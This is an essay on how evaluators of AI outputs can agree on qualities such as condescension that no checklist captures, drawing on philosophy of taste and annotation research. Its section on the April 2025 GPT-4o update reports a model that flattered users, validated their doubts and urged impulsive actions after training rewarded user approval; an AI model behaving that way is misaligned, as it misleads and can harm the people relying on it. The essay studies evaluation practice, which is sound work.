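# How evaluators can agree on qualities of AI outputs that no rule defines

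## Judgements that no list of criteria settles

Companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, pay people called evaluators to judge what the models write. Some of these judgements are easy to check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Many are harder, such as whether a reply is condescending, a story is well written, or a piece of advice would do harm. The companies use these judgements to train the next model, compare versions and decide whether a version is fit for release, so it matters whether evaluators who read the same reply agree, and whether their verdict is correct.

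The usual remedy for disagreement is a rubric, a written set of criteria or descriptions of each level of quality. A criterion is a stated feature whose presence or absence should settle the question. Rubrics work well when the quality consists only of the listed features. They work less well for a quality like condescension, which most adults can recognise but can also miss, and which nobody seems able to capture in a list that decides every case. A verdict on such a quality is a *non-criterial judgement*, meaning that it can be right or wrong but no list of stated features settles it.

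Mere preference fails the first half of that definition. An evaluator who says that she likes short replies has reported a fact about herself, and a colleague who likes long ones does not contradict her. If she says that a reply talks down to a widow, she has said something about the reply, and a colleague who denies it does contradict her. The British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, drew the same line when he set aside "taste" in the sense of personal liking and kept the word for an ability to notice things. Immanuel Kant had gone further in his *Critique of Judgement* of 1790. Someone who finds a wine pleasant is content to say that it pleases him, Kant thought, but someone who calls a thing beautiful claims everyone else's assent, and claims it without any proof that could compel it. Both parts of Kant's point carry over to evaluation. If a verdict of condescension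 made no claim on other people, there would be no reason to want evaluators to agree, and if a proof existed, one evaluator with the proof would be enough. (Kant was writing about beauty. Whether anyone may claim *everyone's* assent about condescension, a word that people of different ages and regions use differently, is less clear.)

A vague rule, such as an instruction that replies should not be long, poses a different problem. Nobody can say at which word a reply becomes long, and there is no good reason to treat a reply of 250 words differently from one of 251. But everyone knows that length is the only feature that counts, so a manager can end the argument by choosing a limit. According to a book-length essay on the philosophy site 3:16 AM, one can demand a cutoff in a series of near-identical cases but cannot always pretend to have discovered a hidden line. Condescension has borderline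 cases too, and evaluators who set a cutoff there should be just as open about having chosen it. Its special difficulty is that even in clear cases, six people may agree at once that a reply is condescending without having a list of criteria that would have told them so.

The education researcher Royce Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, defined a qualitative judgement as one that the appraiser makes directly, with the person's brain as both source and instrument, and that a non-expert could not reproduce by following any set of measures or formal procedures. This distinguishes it from a measurement such as a word count. Sadler excluded certain technical tasks from his argument because their quality consists entirely of effectiveness, efficiency and robustness, which an assessor can establish by counting, timing and testing. Writing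 code to pass a set of tests is a task of this kind, whereas assessing a letter of condolence requires qualitative judgement.

### A checklist that fails in both directions

In an invented case, a company runs a general-purpose assistant, and some of its users have recently lost a relative. Six evaluators read the assistant's replies to these users and judge whether each one is condescending. To keep their judgements consistent, their manager draws up a checklist. A reply passes if it acknowledges the death, does not tell users what they feel or explain anything they plainly know, and contains no pet names, unrequested advice about grieving, or stock consolations such as "they're in a better place".

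A man writes that his father died on Tuesday and asks which documents the bank will want before it closes the account. The assistant says it is sorry about his father. It tells him there are four documents but that it would be best not to look at them all at once. It names only the first, the death certificate, and says he can come back to hear about the second when he has found it. This reply passes all six items, but it is condescending. Suppose that all six evaluators say so without hesitation.

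A retired nurse then writes to the assistant. For forty years she told other families to eat properly and get some sleep. Now her husband is dead, she is living on toast at three in the morning, and she asks the assistant to tell her off the way she used to tell them. The assistant calls her "love", says that toast is not a dinner and that she is worn out, and orders her to eat an egg and go to bed. It never mentions the death. The reply fails four of the six items, but none of the six evaluators finds it condescending, because the assistant speaks to her the way she asked.

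The manager can amend the list, perhaps by adding that a reply must give all the information at once. But another user may write that she cannot hold more than one thing in her head this week and would like the documents one at a time. The words that insulted the man would be considerate to her, so the new item needs an exception for users who ask. Some users will be overwhelmed but not ask, so the exception must also cover users who seem overwhelmed, and deciding who seems overwhelmed takes the kind of judgement that the list was supposed to replace.

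### Sibley's argument

Sibley's paper offers a reason to expect the same trouble even with a better checklist. He began by sorting remarks about works of art. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can report that a painting uses pale colours and has kneeling figures in the foreground. Seeing that it is serene, or that it lacks balance, also takes perceptiveness. Sibley called words like "serene", "delicate", "graceful" and "garish" aesthetic terms.

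Sibley's first premise is that the aesthetic qualities we detect by taste depend on plainer features that we can see and hear. A vase, for example, is delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines. A listener can nearly always ask for this kind of explanation, even when the speaker struggles to give one, and a good critic can often identify the right one.

The second premise is that no collection of those plainer features is ever sufficient for the aesthetic term. He argued for it by showing that aesthetic terms don't fit even progressively looser kinds of concept. "Square" has strict conditions, four equal sides and four right angles, while things are graceful for endlessly different reasons. "Intelligent" and "lazy" have no such conditions, and the list of relevant features stays open. But each feature counts in one direction only (skill at chess is never a reason for calling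 someone unintelligent), and a person with enough of them is indisputably intelligent. However many facts someone learns about a vase's colour, curve and thickness, they never have to admit that it is delicate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had described a further type of concept, which is defeasible. For example, offer and acceptance make a contract unless something such as fraud, duress or lunacy voids it. Someone who learns that nothing voids the agreement can conclude that a contract exists, but someone who learns that an object has no angular or heavy features still cannot conclude that it is graceful.

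That leaves features that typically go with a quality, as slimness, lightness and pale colour go with delicacy. Sibley conceded that people say "graceful because she is so light" and never "graceful because she is so heavy", which makes lightness look like a condition. He answered that the features typical of "delicate" are virtually the same as those typical of "insipid", "anaemic" and "washed out", so a full description in terms of delicate-making features may turn out to describe something insipid. The same problem arises with condescension. Short sentences, a gentle tone, a step-by-step pace and frequent reassurance are typical of both considerate and condescending replies to a grieving person.

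He allowed some exceptions. Conditions can rule out an aesthetic term, since a picture made up entirely of very pale greys and blues cannot be garish. In a few marginal cases, a description may even be enough to show that a term applies, as with a face so bad that it would be hideous however it was described. Apart from these rare cases, no set of conditions is enough to show that an aesthetic term applies.

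Applying that conclusion to the six evaluators takes some care. Condescension is not obviously an aesthetic quality, and Sibley placed "discourteous", which seems close in meaning to "condescending", among the loosely governed concepts with "intelligent". Tomáš Kulka raises a second doubt in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*. He thinks Sibley was right about terms of praise such as "beautiful" but wrong about terms of blame such as "ugly" and "boring", because one can often state conditions that warrant those words. "Condescending" is a term of blame, and it is easy to invent a reply that a description alone shows to be condescending, such as one that explains to a widower, in baby talk, what "dead" means.

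These doubts seem partly right, since a checklist can catch gross condescension and a team would be foolish not to use one for that. But on Sibley's account, the features relevant to a loosely governed concept such as "intelligent" count in one direction only, whereas giving the documents one at a time counted against one reply and would have counted in favour of the same reply to somebody else. Regular metre varies in the same way in his example of two poems, making one powerful and the other monotonous. Sibley also granted that with words like "intelligent" there may be no rules for how many features are needed, in what combination or to what degree, and that people apply such words to new cases by judgement, guided by examples and precedents. An evaluation team would therefore need most of the same working methods whichever group "condescending" belongs to.

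Ludwig Wittgenstein's late remarks are closer to the evaluators' task than anything about vases, because they concern how people judge one another, for instance whether someone's show of feeling is genuine. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he held that a person can get better at this by learning correct judgements, not a technique. *Music as Knowledge of Human Beings* (Guter, 2023) explains that the evidence for such judgements is "imponderable". It consists of subtleties of glance, gesture and tone that can make an observer certain even when the observer can't say which of them did so. Some people learn to read this evidence and some can teach it, through varied experience and tips. There are also rules, but in Wittgenstein's words they "do not form a system, and only experienced people can apply them right." This fairly describes the manager's checklist. "Avoid pet names" is a good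 tip for a new evaluator, but she needs some experience to see that it does not apply to the nurse.

Evaluators can still be sure of some judgements. Sorgiovanni, writing on Wittgenstein in the *Nordic Wittgenstein Review*, points out that one can be objectively certain of another person's state of mind in a particular setting even though the rules of evidence for that state remain uncertain in general. The evaluators' unanimous judgement about the treasure hunt has this kind of certainty. Appelqvist (2023), in *Wittgenstein and Aesthetics*, reads Wittgenstein in a tradition that stresses his affinities with Kant. The affinity is clear here, because the evaluators hold their judgement to be correct but cannot prove it.

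### What preset criteria leave out

Sadler encountered the same problem in university marking, where fixed criteria had displaced overall impressions since the mid-1990s. He criticises analytic grading, in which the assessor judges a piece of work separately on each preset criterion and then combines the results, usually by a formula. The alternative is holistic judgement, which gives one verdict on the whole work. Sadler identified patterns in how academics mark and refined them in conversation with colleagues, so he can show that these patterns occur, but not how often. His explanations for them can be judged separately from that evidence, however, and most apply to AI outputs almost unchanged.

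Criteria that look distinct on paper overlap when an assessor applies them to actual work. After scoring the first few, assessors often find that a later one covers nothing new. For example, an evaluator who has marked down a reply for telling the user what she feels may wonder whether its unrequested advice about grieving is a second fault or the same one.

Rubrics also leave out relevant criteria. Published lists for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists, and there were still others. Any usable rubric is therefore a small sample, and the most important feature of some pieces of work will fall outside it. An assessor who notices such a feature cannot easily take it into account, because announcing the criteria in advance amounts to a promise to use only those. Some features may be impossible to put into words.

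The common formula gives each criterion a weight and sums the scores, so strength on any criterion can make up for weakness on any other. Assessors need not think that way. They may regard one failure as fatal or one excellence as decisive, and they may respond to combinations of criteria. Six criteria yield 15 pairs and over 40 larger groupings, and a weighted sum ignores all of them. In the running case, using a person's first name is friendly and giving an instruction is helpful, but "Now, Margaret, go and find a pen" is neither. Sadler reports that when the total contradicts their overall impression, many assessors quietly adjust the separate scores until the total matches it. If evaluators of AI outputs do the same, a company that studies its criterion scores to find out why replies are failing will be studying scores that evaluators adjusted to fit an overall impression.

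He proposed a stringent test for any list of criteria. The tester tries to find, create or adapt one piece of work that is plainly outstanding without excelling on every criterion, and another that is strong on every criterion but not good. The list is sufficient only if both attempts fail. The nurse's reply and the treasure hunt are the same two kinds of counterexample, applied to condescension instead of quality, and together they show that the manager's list is insufficient. A team can run this test on any rubric in an afternoon, before spending money on evaluators.

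Sadler's claim about holistic judgement concerns validity, meaning how far a verdict reflects the quality it is about. A holistic judgement can take everything relevant into account, including qualities that a preset list leaves out. He does not conclude that overall impressions are trustworthy. He lists the known failings of holistic marking, including fatigue, the influence of one script on the next, bias for or against particular students, and standards that slide over a long session, and he expects some of these to affect criterion-by-criterion scoring too. Finding out which method produces better scores in practice requires experiments.

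### Two objections

The rules may exist without anyone having found them yet, just as people once could not say what made substances acidic. The philosopher Eddy Zemach, as Kulka reports, argued that if no rules governed an aesthetic term, nobody could tell its correct use from its incorrect use, and the term would mean nothing. Kulka replies that negative conditions already mark some uses as mistakes. One can know that "garish" is wrong for the pale grey picture without having a formula for when it is right.

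Zemach also argued that a work's aesthetic qualities must follow from a complete description of it in non-aesthetic terms, such as a score for a piece of music or a table of coordinates and colour numbers for a painting. Kulka accepts this but denies that it yields a rule. A description that fits exactly one work supports no generalisation, so "anything identical to this painting is well balanced" means only that this painting is well balanced. The inference fails if the description leaves out even a little, because one could twist the Mona Lisa's mouth and cross her eyes while changing less than one per cent of the colour table. The problem is worse for text, since the complete description of an assistant's reply is the reply itself, and a single word ("Now, Margaret") can change its tone.

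Sibley argued that neither a shortage of words nor sheer complexity explains the difficulty. It would remain even if every shade and curve had a name, because the colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. His argument is persuasive but not a proof, since he showed only that the familiar kinds of rule do not fit, and no one can survey every possible kind. Still, proposed rules for condescension tend to fail in the same way. For example, it may well be true in every case that a reply is condescending if it gives people less than they can cope with, but this is no use as a criterion because it takes as much discernment to apply as the word "condescending" itself.

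Another objection is that the thesis gives reasons no role in supporting a judgement. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Reasoned and Unreasoned Judgment*, observes that people defend aesthetic judgements by pointing to non-aesthetic features, such as colours or rhythm, and that this seems to show the judgement is reasonable. If so, the features give it inferential support, which Sibley denied. Cavedon-Taylor holds that one judgement can rest on both perception and inference. This is compatible with the definition of a non-criterial judgement, because a reason can support a verdict without settling it. An evaluator who says "he asked for four documents and got one" has given an excellent reason without giving a rule that she would be willing to apply to the next user.

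The other objection is that a statistical model would be the rule if it were fitted to thousands of replies and the evaluators' verdicts on them, and then predicted the verdicts from the text nearly every time. Sibley considered a simpler case, in which a man with no sensitivity works out generalisations by patient observation and often says the right thing about pictures. According to Sibley, the man has guessed that an object is delicate and has not seen it. A slight change in the object may make his generalisations fail, and he would not notice if others told him falsely, with a bogus explanation, that something was delicate. Zemach thought Sibley underestimated the man, since a colour-blind physicist can pick out red things by wavelength without ever seeing red. Kulka replies that red objects share a physical property by which to pick them out, whereas well-balanced pictures do not. He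 compares a Bellini, a Jawlensky and a Braque, all well balanced, and finds nothing else that they have in common.

None of the three had today's language models in mind, and it would be rash to base the reply on the assumption that the machine will fail. The claim that the man with the notebook will be unreliable is a factual prediction, and it may be false of a system that has learned from enough verdicts. Sadler summarises older research on formulas that imitate expert judges, and the mixed results are a reason for caution. In some settings the formula matched or beat the experts, in others the experts consistently won, and sometimes equal or even random weights did nearly as well as the fitted ones.

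A better answer is to accept that the model is accurate. Sibley's first premise implies that *some* function leads from a reply and its full context to the verdict, because two replies that are alike in every respect, context included, cannot differ in condescension. It would be unsurprising if a large model approximated that function. But the model still doesn't supply a list of stated features. When two evaluators disagree and it returns "condescending, 83 per cent", neither of them has learned a reason to change her mind. The model also took its standard from evaluators, so if they were wrong, a perfect fit will reproduce their mistake. Sadler similarly argues that grading formulas have no independent standard to be fitted to, and that fitting them to assessors' holistic verdicts concedes that those verdicts come first.

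### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trusted its measurements over this kind of judgement when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models that ran ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, two days after the rollout, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

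The post describes how OpenAI reviewed models at the time. Automated tests scored a candidate on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and separate safety tests could block a launch. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version, and the company compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", which it said involved an element of judgement and taste. For this update, the automated test results generally looked good and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and wrote afterwards that this was the wrong call.

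The update had the same defect as the treasure hunt, on a larger scale. It did well on everything OpenAI had thought to measure, but no launch test measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its published statement of intended behaviour, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but training had pushed the model towards what the A/B test rewarded. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects other explanations from staff. One model designer blamed the standing instructions that went out with the update, and the head of model behaviour said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

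The developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is fair, but the episode is weaker evidence for expert intuition than it first appears. The testers did not report sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. They had noticed something they could not yet name, and the experience would have been the same for them whether it was Wittgenstein's imponderable evidence or a false alarm.

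OpenAI said it was building tests for sycophancy into its launch process. This adds the missing item to the list of things to check, which should help with sycophancy but do little for the next fault that has no name yet. The more interesting commitment was to treat personality and other behaviour as possible grounds for stopping a launch, and to stop one on qualitative signals alone even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI also planned to give spot checks more weight and to add an optional trial phase in which users could comment before release. Letting testers' unease block a launch is useful only if that unease tends to predict real faults. OpenAI did not say in its post how many testers felt that something was off, how many felt nothing, or how often the same people had been uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

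## Deciding whose agreement is wanted, and whether to want it

When some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update but its users liked it, the company had to decide which group to believe. Any team that collects judgements faces this choice, and it is easier to make before the judgements come in. The team has to decide who its evaluators should be and whether they should all apply one standard or each report their own view.

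### One standard or a record of differences

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, named the two options. In *prescriptive annotation*, the people who label the data all try to apply one belief, set out in the project's guidelines, instead of their own opinions. In *descriptive annotation*, they give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. Röttger and colleagues don't think either is better in general. They say most creators of language datasets had not chosen between them, and they object to this because the labels then neither record a range of beliefs that anyone can interpret nor apply one belief consistently.

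Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference with an experiment. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the second group's question but had only a short definition. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when people always agree, was .20 in the first group, .78 in the second and .15 in the third.

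The most useful result for an evaluation team is that telling the third group a standard existed, and briefly defining it, produced no more agreement than asking people for their feelings. The posts that divided the third group did not differ systematically from those that divided the first. People with little guidance seem to fall back on their own views, however the question is worded.

The choice also changes what a disagreement means. Under a single standard, a disagreement is a problem to fix, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In a survey, it may be what the team wanted to learn or it may be a mistake, and it is hard to tell which without a correct answer. A high kappa in a survey therefore doesn't show that the work was good. Röttger and colleagues say it can at best show how subjective the question is.

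A company deciding whether to release a model needs one standard for judging whether the replies are good enough. Training usually requires one standard too. For example, engineers who build a moderation tool for a social network need labels that follow the network's policy. But developers can also train a model on the whole spread of verdicts, or model each annotator separately, and for that they need descriptive data. A survey of offence is descriptive by nature. Röttger and colleagues cite surveys in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. The surveys would have shown much less of either difference if all the annotators had followed one set of guidelines. Such surveys also need many people, so six evaluators cannot tell a company what bereaved people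 in general find condescending. One project collected opinions from 641 annotators on just 15 examples.

The release decision in the invented case therefore calls for one standard, but detailed guidelines are a doubtful way to get it. All six evaluators could fill in the manager's checklist identically and agree perfectly that the treasure hunt was a good reply. Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a real case of this kind in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. Researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes into categories of violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

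A team can instead hold its evaluators to one standard through examples, practice and discussion. The standard is still prescriptive, even though no document states it in full, because evaluators apply it in place of their own preferences. However, Röttger and colleagues see a benefit in written guidelines, which outsiders can read and object to. A team whose standard exists mainly in examples loses most of that benefit unless it publishes them.

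### The case against seeking agreement

Some researchers, called perspectivists, reject the aim of a single correct label for questions like these. They think the right label can depend on who is judging, and that merging everyone's labels destroys information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of perspectivism, in which researchers consider several perspectives only while collecting labels, from a strong form, in which the model's output reflects them too. Perspectivists have two main objections to agreement. The first is that a majority vote erases minority views, and a model that learns from the result will repeat the majority's view to everyone. The second is that treating the minority's labels as mistakes confuses a difference in values with an error.

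Suppose that one of the six evaluators is seventy-four and the others are under forty. The assistant often ends its replies by asking whether the user has someone younger who could help with the online forms. She finds this condescending every time, and the other five never do. A majority vote passes all these replies, and a manager who checks how often each evaluator disagrees with the majority will conclude that she needs retraining. But many users who have just lost a husband or wife are about her age, so she may react as most of the people who receive these replies would.

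Many disagreements are less troubling. Khurana and colleagues separate ambiguity, where information needed for the judgement is missing, from what they call polyphony, where the meaning is clear but several perspectives on it are valid. A comment that contains a reclaimed slur is ambiguous until one knows who wrote it. "I hate boomers" is clear enough, but people differ over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. Two evaluators who disagree about a brisk reply may simply be imagining different users, and another line about the user may settle the matter without suppressing anybody's view. The seventy-four-year-old and her colleagues have the same information and still disagree, so pressing her to agree would have a cost. (Telling the two situations apart in practice means examining why evaluators differ on particular replies.)

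Kraus and Kroll similarly distinguish between kinds of task. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Recognising sexist language depends on people's beliefs and experience, so some of the disagreement is signal that a team should keep, though carelessness and unclear instructions still add noise. They recommend sampling evaluators from a model's users when those users have to accept its decisions.

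They tried this at a large technology company that was choosing between two filters for stopping unsuitable questions from reaching an assistant. On 7,795 questions about values or controversial subjects, the stricter filter blocked 988 that the other let through, while the reverse happened only 23 times. Kraus and Kroll took 50 of the questions that only the stricter filter blocked and gave ten each to 80 people who resembled the product's users. Agreement was low, at .21 on a measure interpreted much like kappa. Kraus and Kroll averaged the answers instead of pressing for consensus, found that they leaned towards "yes", and recommended the stricter filter.

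So a team can act on the judgements of people who disagree. The weakness of the exercise is that participants judged whether each question called for a subjective or value-based response, not whether the assistant should refuse it. Someone may well think that a question about religion calls for an opinion and still want an answer.

The best reply to the perspectivists is that a company with one assistant cannot avoid having a standard. If it takes a vote, it adopts the majority's standard, and if it does nothing, it keeps whatever the model picked up in training. It does better to choose openly, and it can state whose standard it applied, how many evaluators dissented and on which replies. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to apply risks disregarding minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

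This reply is correct but incomplete, because publishing the dissent does not help the next widow who is asked about a younger helper. A strong perspectivist would want the assistant to adapt to her. For condescension, this concedes less than it seems to, because the question was always whether a reply talks down to *this* user, and one standard can require different replies to different people. But strong perspectivism has unsolved problems. Khurana and colleagues reviewed how 64 papers evaluated models of this kind and found that none had studied how to present several perspectives without spoiling the user's experience. They also leave open how much weight to give a view that only one person holds. Whatever method of reporting the company uses, it still needs evaluators who can tell whether its question about a younger helper is condescending to someone of seventy-four.

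### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of critics who have strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He held that beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a quality of the object, but he didn't think this made everyone's taste equally good. He thought it absurd, for example, to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal.

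He explained delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other finds a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Someone with delicate taste notices small ingredients in a mixture. Practice means long experience with one kind of work, including returning to the same piece, because a first reading is hurried and something florid can please at first but soon grow tiresome. Comparison gives a critic a sense of the range of quality, since someone who has seen only poor work will admire it. A critic free from prejudice judges a work from the position of its intended audience. A critic with good sense keeps the work's purpose in mind and sees how the parts serve it.

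An employer can supply practice and comparison. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) follows an earlier commentator and describes both as procedures for improving taste, not characteristics of a person. An evaluator who reads several hundred replies, from excellent to dreadful, will have had both. Employers can select evaluators for good sense. Delicacy calls for both selection and training, since Hume thought people differ in it by nature but that nothing improves it more than practice. Employers can reduce prejudice by hiding which model wrote each reply, but evaluators must still be able to put themselves in the user's position. Evaluators can be free from prejudice in this sense and still draw on their own experience. Someone whose husband has died may find it easier to take up the widow's position.

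But to select evaluators for delicacy, the manager seems to need to know which verdicts are right, which is what she hired them to find out. Philosophers have long accused Hume of the same circularity. As Peter Kivy put it, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. Windsor argues that Hume escapes this circle. Good sense and freedom from prejudice can be checked against matters of fact. For delicacy, Hume relies on works that have pleased people across centuries and nations, such as Homer's. Critics can draw general rules from those works and use them, like the key in the barrel, to show that one critic noticed a real blemish that another missed. Windsor admits that the test of time is fallible. Caravaggio, for instance, was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century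 until the early twentieth.

An assistant's reply hasn't been tested by centuries of readers. The nearest substitute is a set of plain cases on which almost everyone agrees after a careful reading. The manager can hire people who judge those correctly, then trust them with harder ones. This breaks the circle only if skill with plain cases carries over to subtle ones, and Hume gave a reason to doubt that it does when he wrote that "a good palate is not tried by strong flavours". In a more demanding test, the manager could insert one slightly overfamiliar phrase into a good reply and see who notices. People would still have to agree that the phrase made the reply worse, but she would know which phrase they were supposed to find.

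Hume thought good judges could differ without anyone being at fault, as a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further, arguing that the judges' joint verdict sets the standard because it encompasses these blameless differences, not because the judges converge. On either reading, the manager can decide whether a dissenter needs retraining by asking whether the evaluator missed something, read in haste, or judged from the wrong position. The seventy-four-year-old did none of these things, but her colleagues may have judged from the wrong position.

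### Users, lay evaluators and experts

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared lay and expert judgement of emotional support, which is close to the bereavement case. GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts whose writers were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two language models then scored all the replies for three kinds of behaviour. *Soothing* comforts the user, *reframing* offers another way to see the situation, and *endorsing* agrees with the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. By their scores, both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more.

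Two raters from a university counselling programme then judged 60 of the replies independently, without knowing which role the model had played. For the lay comparison, 94 adults in the United States each read one post and its three replies and filled in a simplified version of the same rubric. About three people rated each reply.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other (kappa) | .80 | .69 | .40 |
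| Single lay raters with one another (intraclass correlation) | .29 | .27 | .08 |
| Lay average with expert average (kappa) | .53 | .51 | .41 |

The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from the replies and not from the raters or chance, was close to zero for endorsing. In the 30 instances where both experts had marked an endorsing behaviour as present, a majority of the lay raters found it in only 18, or 60 per cent. They seldom found one where both experts saw none, agreeing with the experts in 86 per cent of those instances. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A company that relied on helpfulness ratings would not have learned that the two roles treated users' grievances differently.

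The experts agreed with each other on endorsing about as well as the lay raters' average agreed with the experts' average, so these results don't show that experts can judge endorsement clearly and other people can't. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because averaging removes individual raters' errors, but the behaviour is evidently hard for everyone to judge. With only 60 replies, the experts' true agreement on it could plausibly lie anywhere from .04 to .64. The lay raters also saw only three replies each, which gave them almost none of the practice or comparison Hume called for, and they were reading about other people's distress. How lay evaluators would do after proper training is still unknown.

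*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a similar gap. Agreement between crowd workers and experts ranged from .10 to .63 on a weighted kappa, with a median of .33, and the crowd workers gave higher ratings. The paper suggests they lacked training in the theoretical frameworks the experts used. If so, the crowd workers may have failed to notice that empathy was missing, or they may have been using the word in its everyday sense.

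Experts and lay readers can reach opposite verdicts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and writers trained at top American creative writing programmes to write passages in the style of well-known authors. Readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. When the models worked from a prompt with instructions and examples, the 28 trained writers who served as expert readers strongly preferred the quality of the human writing (odds ratio 0.13, where a figure below 1 favours the human passage). The 516 college-educated general readers preferred the AI's (odds ratio 1.82). Kappa for quality was .41 among the experts and .08 among the general readers, who favoured the AI overall but hardly agreed about particular pairs.

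The experts had apparently disliked something in the AI's text itself, because their preference reversed when the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI's writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for the experts and 5.42 for the general readers. The reversal makes it less likely that the experts, who had also written the human passages but didn't judge their own, were simply siding with their colleagues. The density of clichés explained a modest part of their earlier dislike. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the study is better evidence about readers than about how well AI can write today.

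A follower of Hume would say that the experts noticed clichés that the others missed, whereas Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, would say that the two groups value different things. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and statistically modelled each reader's preferences using 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay people, valued readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes and emotions develop. Models that allowed for combinations of features predicted preferences better than simple weighted sums did, which fits Sadler's complaint about adding up criteria. But each dataset had its own kind of reader, stories and rating form, so some of the difference between experts and lay readers may be a difference between datasets, which weakens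 the evidence for two kinds of taste.

Hume's essay suggests a way to test which explanation is right. He observed that many people who miss a fine stroke on their own can enjoy it once someone points it out. Suppose an expert marks the clichés in a passage that a general reader prefers, and she sees them. If she changes her mind, she had missed something, but if she still prefers the passage, she has a different taste, which a publisher who wants to sell to her should take seriously. The same test works for endorsement. A lay rater who is shown the sentence that takes the user's side can usually be expected to admit that it does, but whether it should is a separate question.

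Which group to ask therefore depends on the question. Users are the authority on whether a reply felt helpful, but the GPT-4o update showed that people can like being flattered. Clinicians are better placed to notice a reply that subtly confirms someone's worst reading of events. For condescension, the closest thing to expertise is probably having been condescended to. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at women journalists, and the company in the invented case could likewise recruit bereaved people, including older ones. With practice and comparison, they would judge these replies better than a random sample of users or a panel of psychologists, although no study cited here has tested that.

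| Purpose | Whose judgement counts | Is agreement a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release a model | Trained evaluators who can take the affected users' position | Yes, on one standard, with dissent on record |
| Training a model towards one intended behaviour | Trained evaluators who apply the developer's standard | Yes |
| Training a model to reflect or adapt to different views | People from each group whose views the model should reflect | No |
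| Surveying what people find offensive | A large, representative sample of the population in question | No |
| Setting a filter that users must accept | A sample of the product's users | No, but the sample must be large enough for a stable result |
| Finding faults that users tend to miss | Domain experts, or lay evaluators whose results match theirs | Yes, on whether the fault is present |
| Learning whether replies feel helpful | Users themselves | No |
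| Judging literary quality | Readers of the kind the writing is for, or experts if the aim is to meet their standard | Among experts, yes, apart from blameless differences of taste |

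## Measuring agreement in a pilot round

A company that wants its evaluators to apply one standard should first find out how much they already agree. It can run a pilot round in which every evaluator judges the same replies alone, before anyone discusses them. If a confident colleague has already told the others that pet names are harmless, they may agree only because she persuaded them, and the manager can no longer learn what each of them would have said unprompted.

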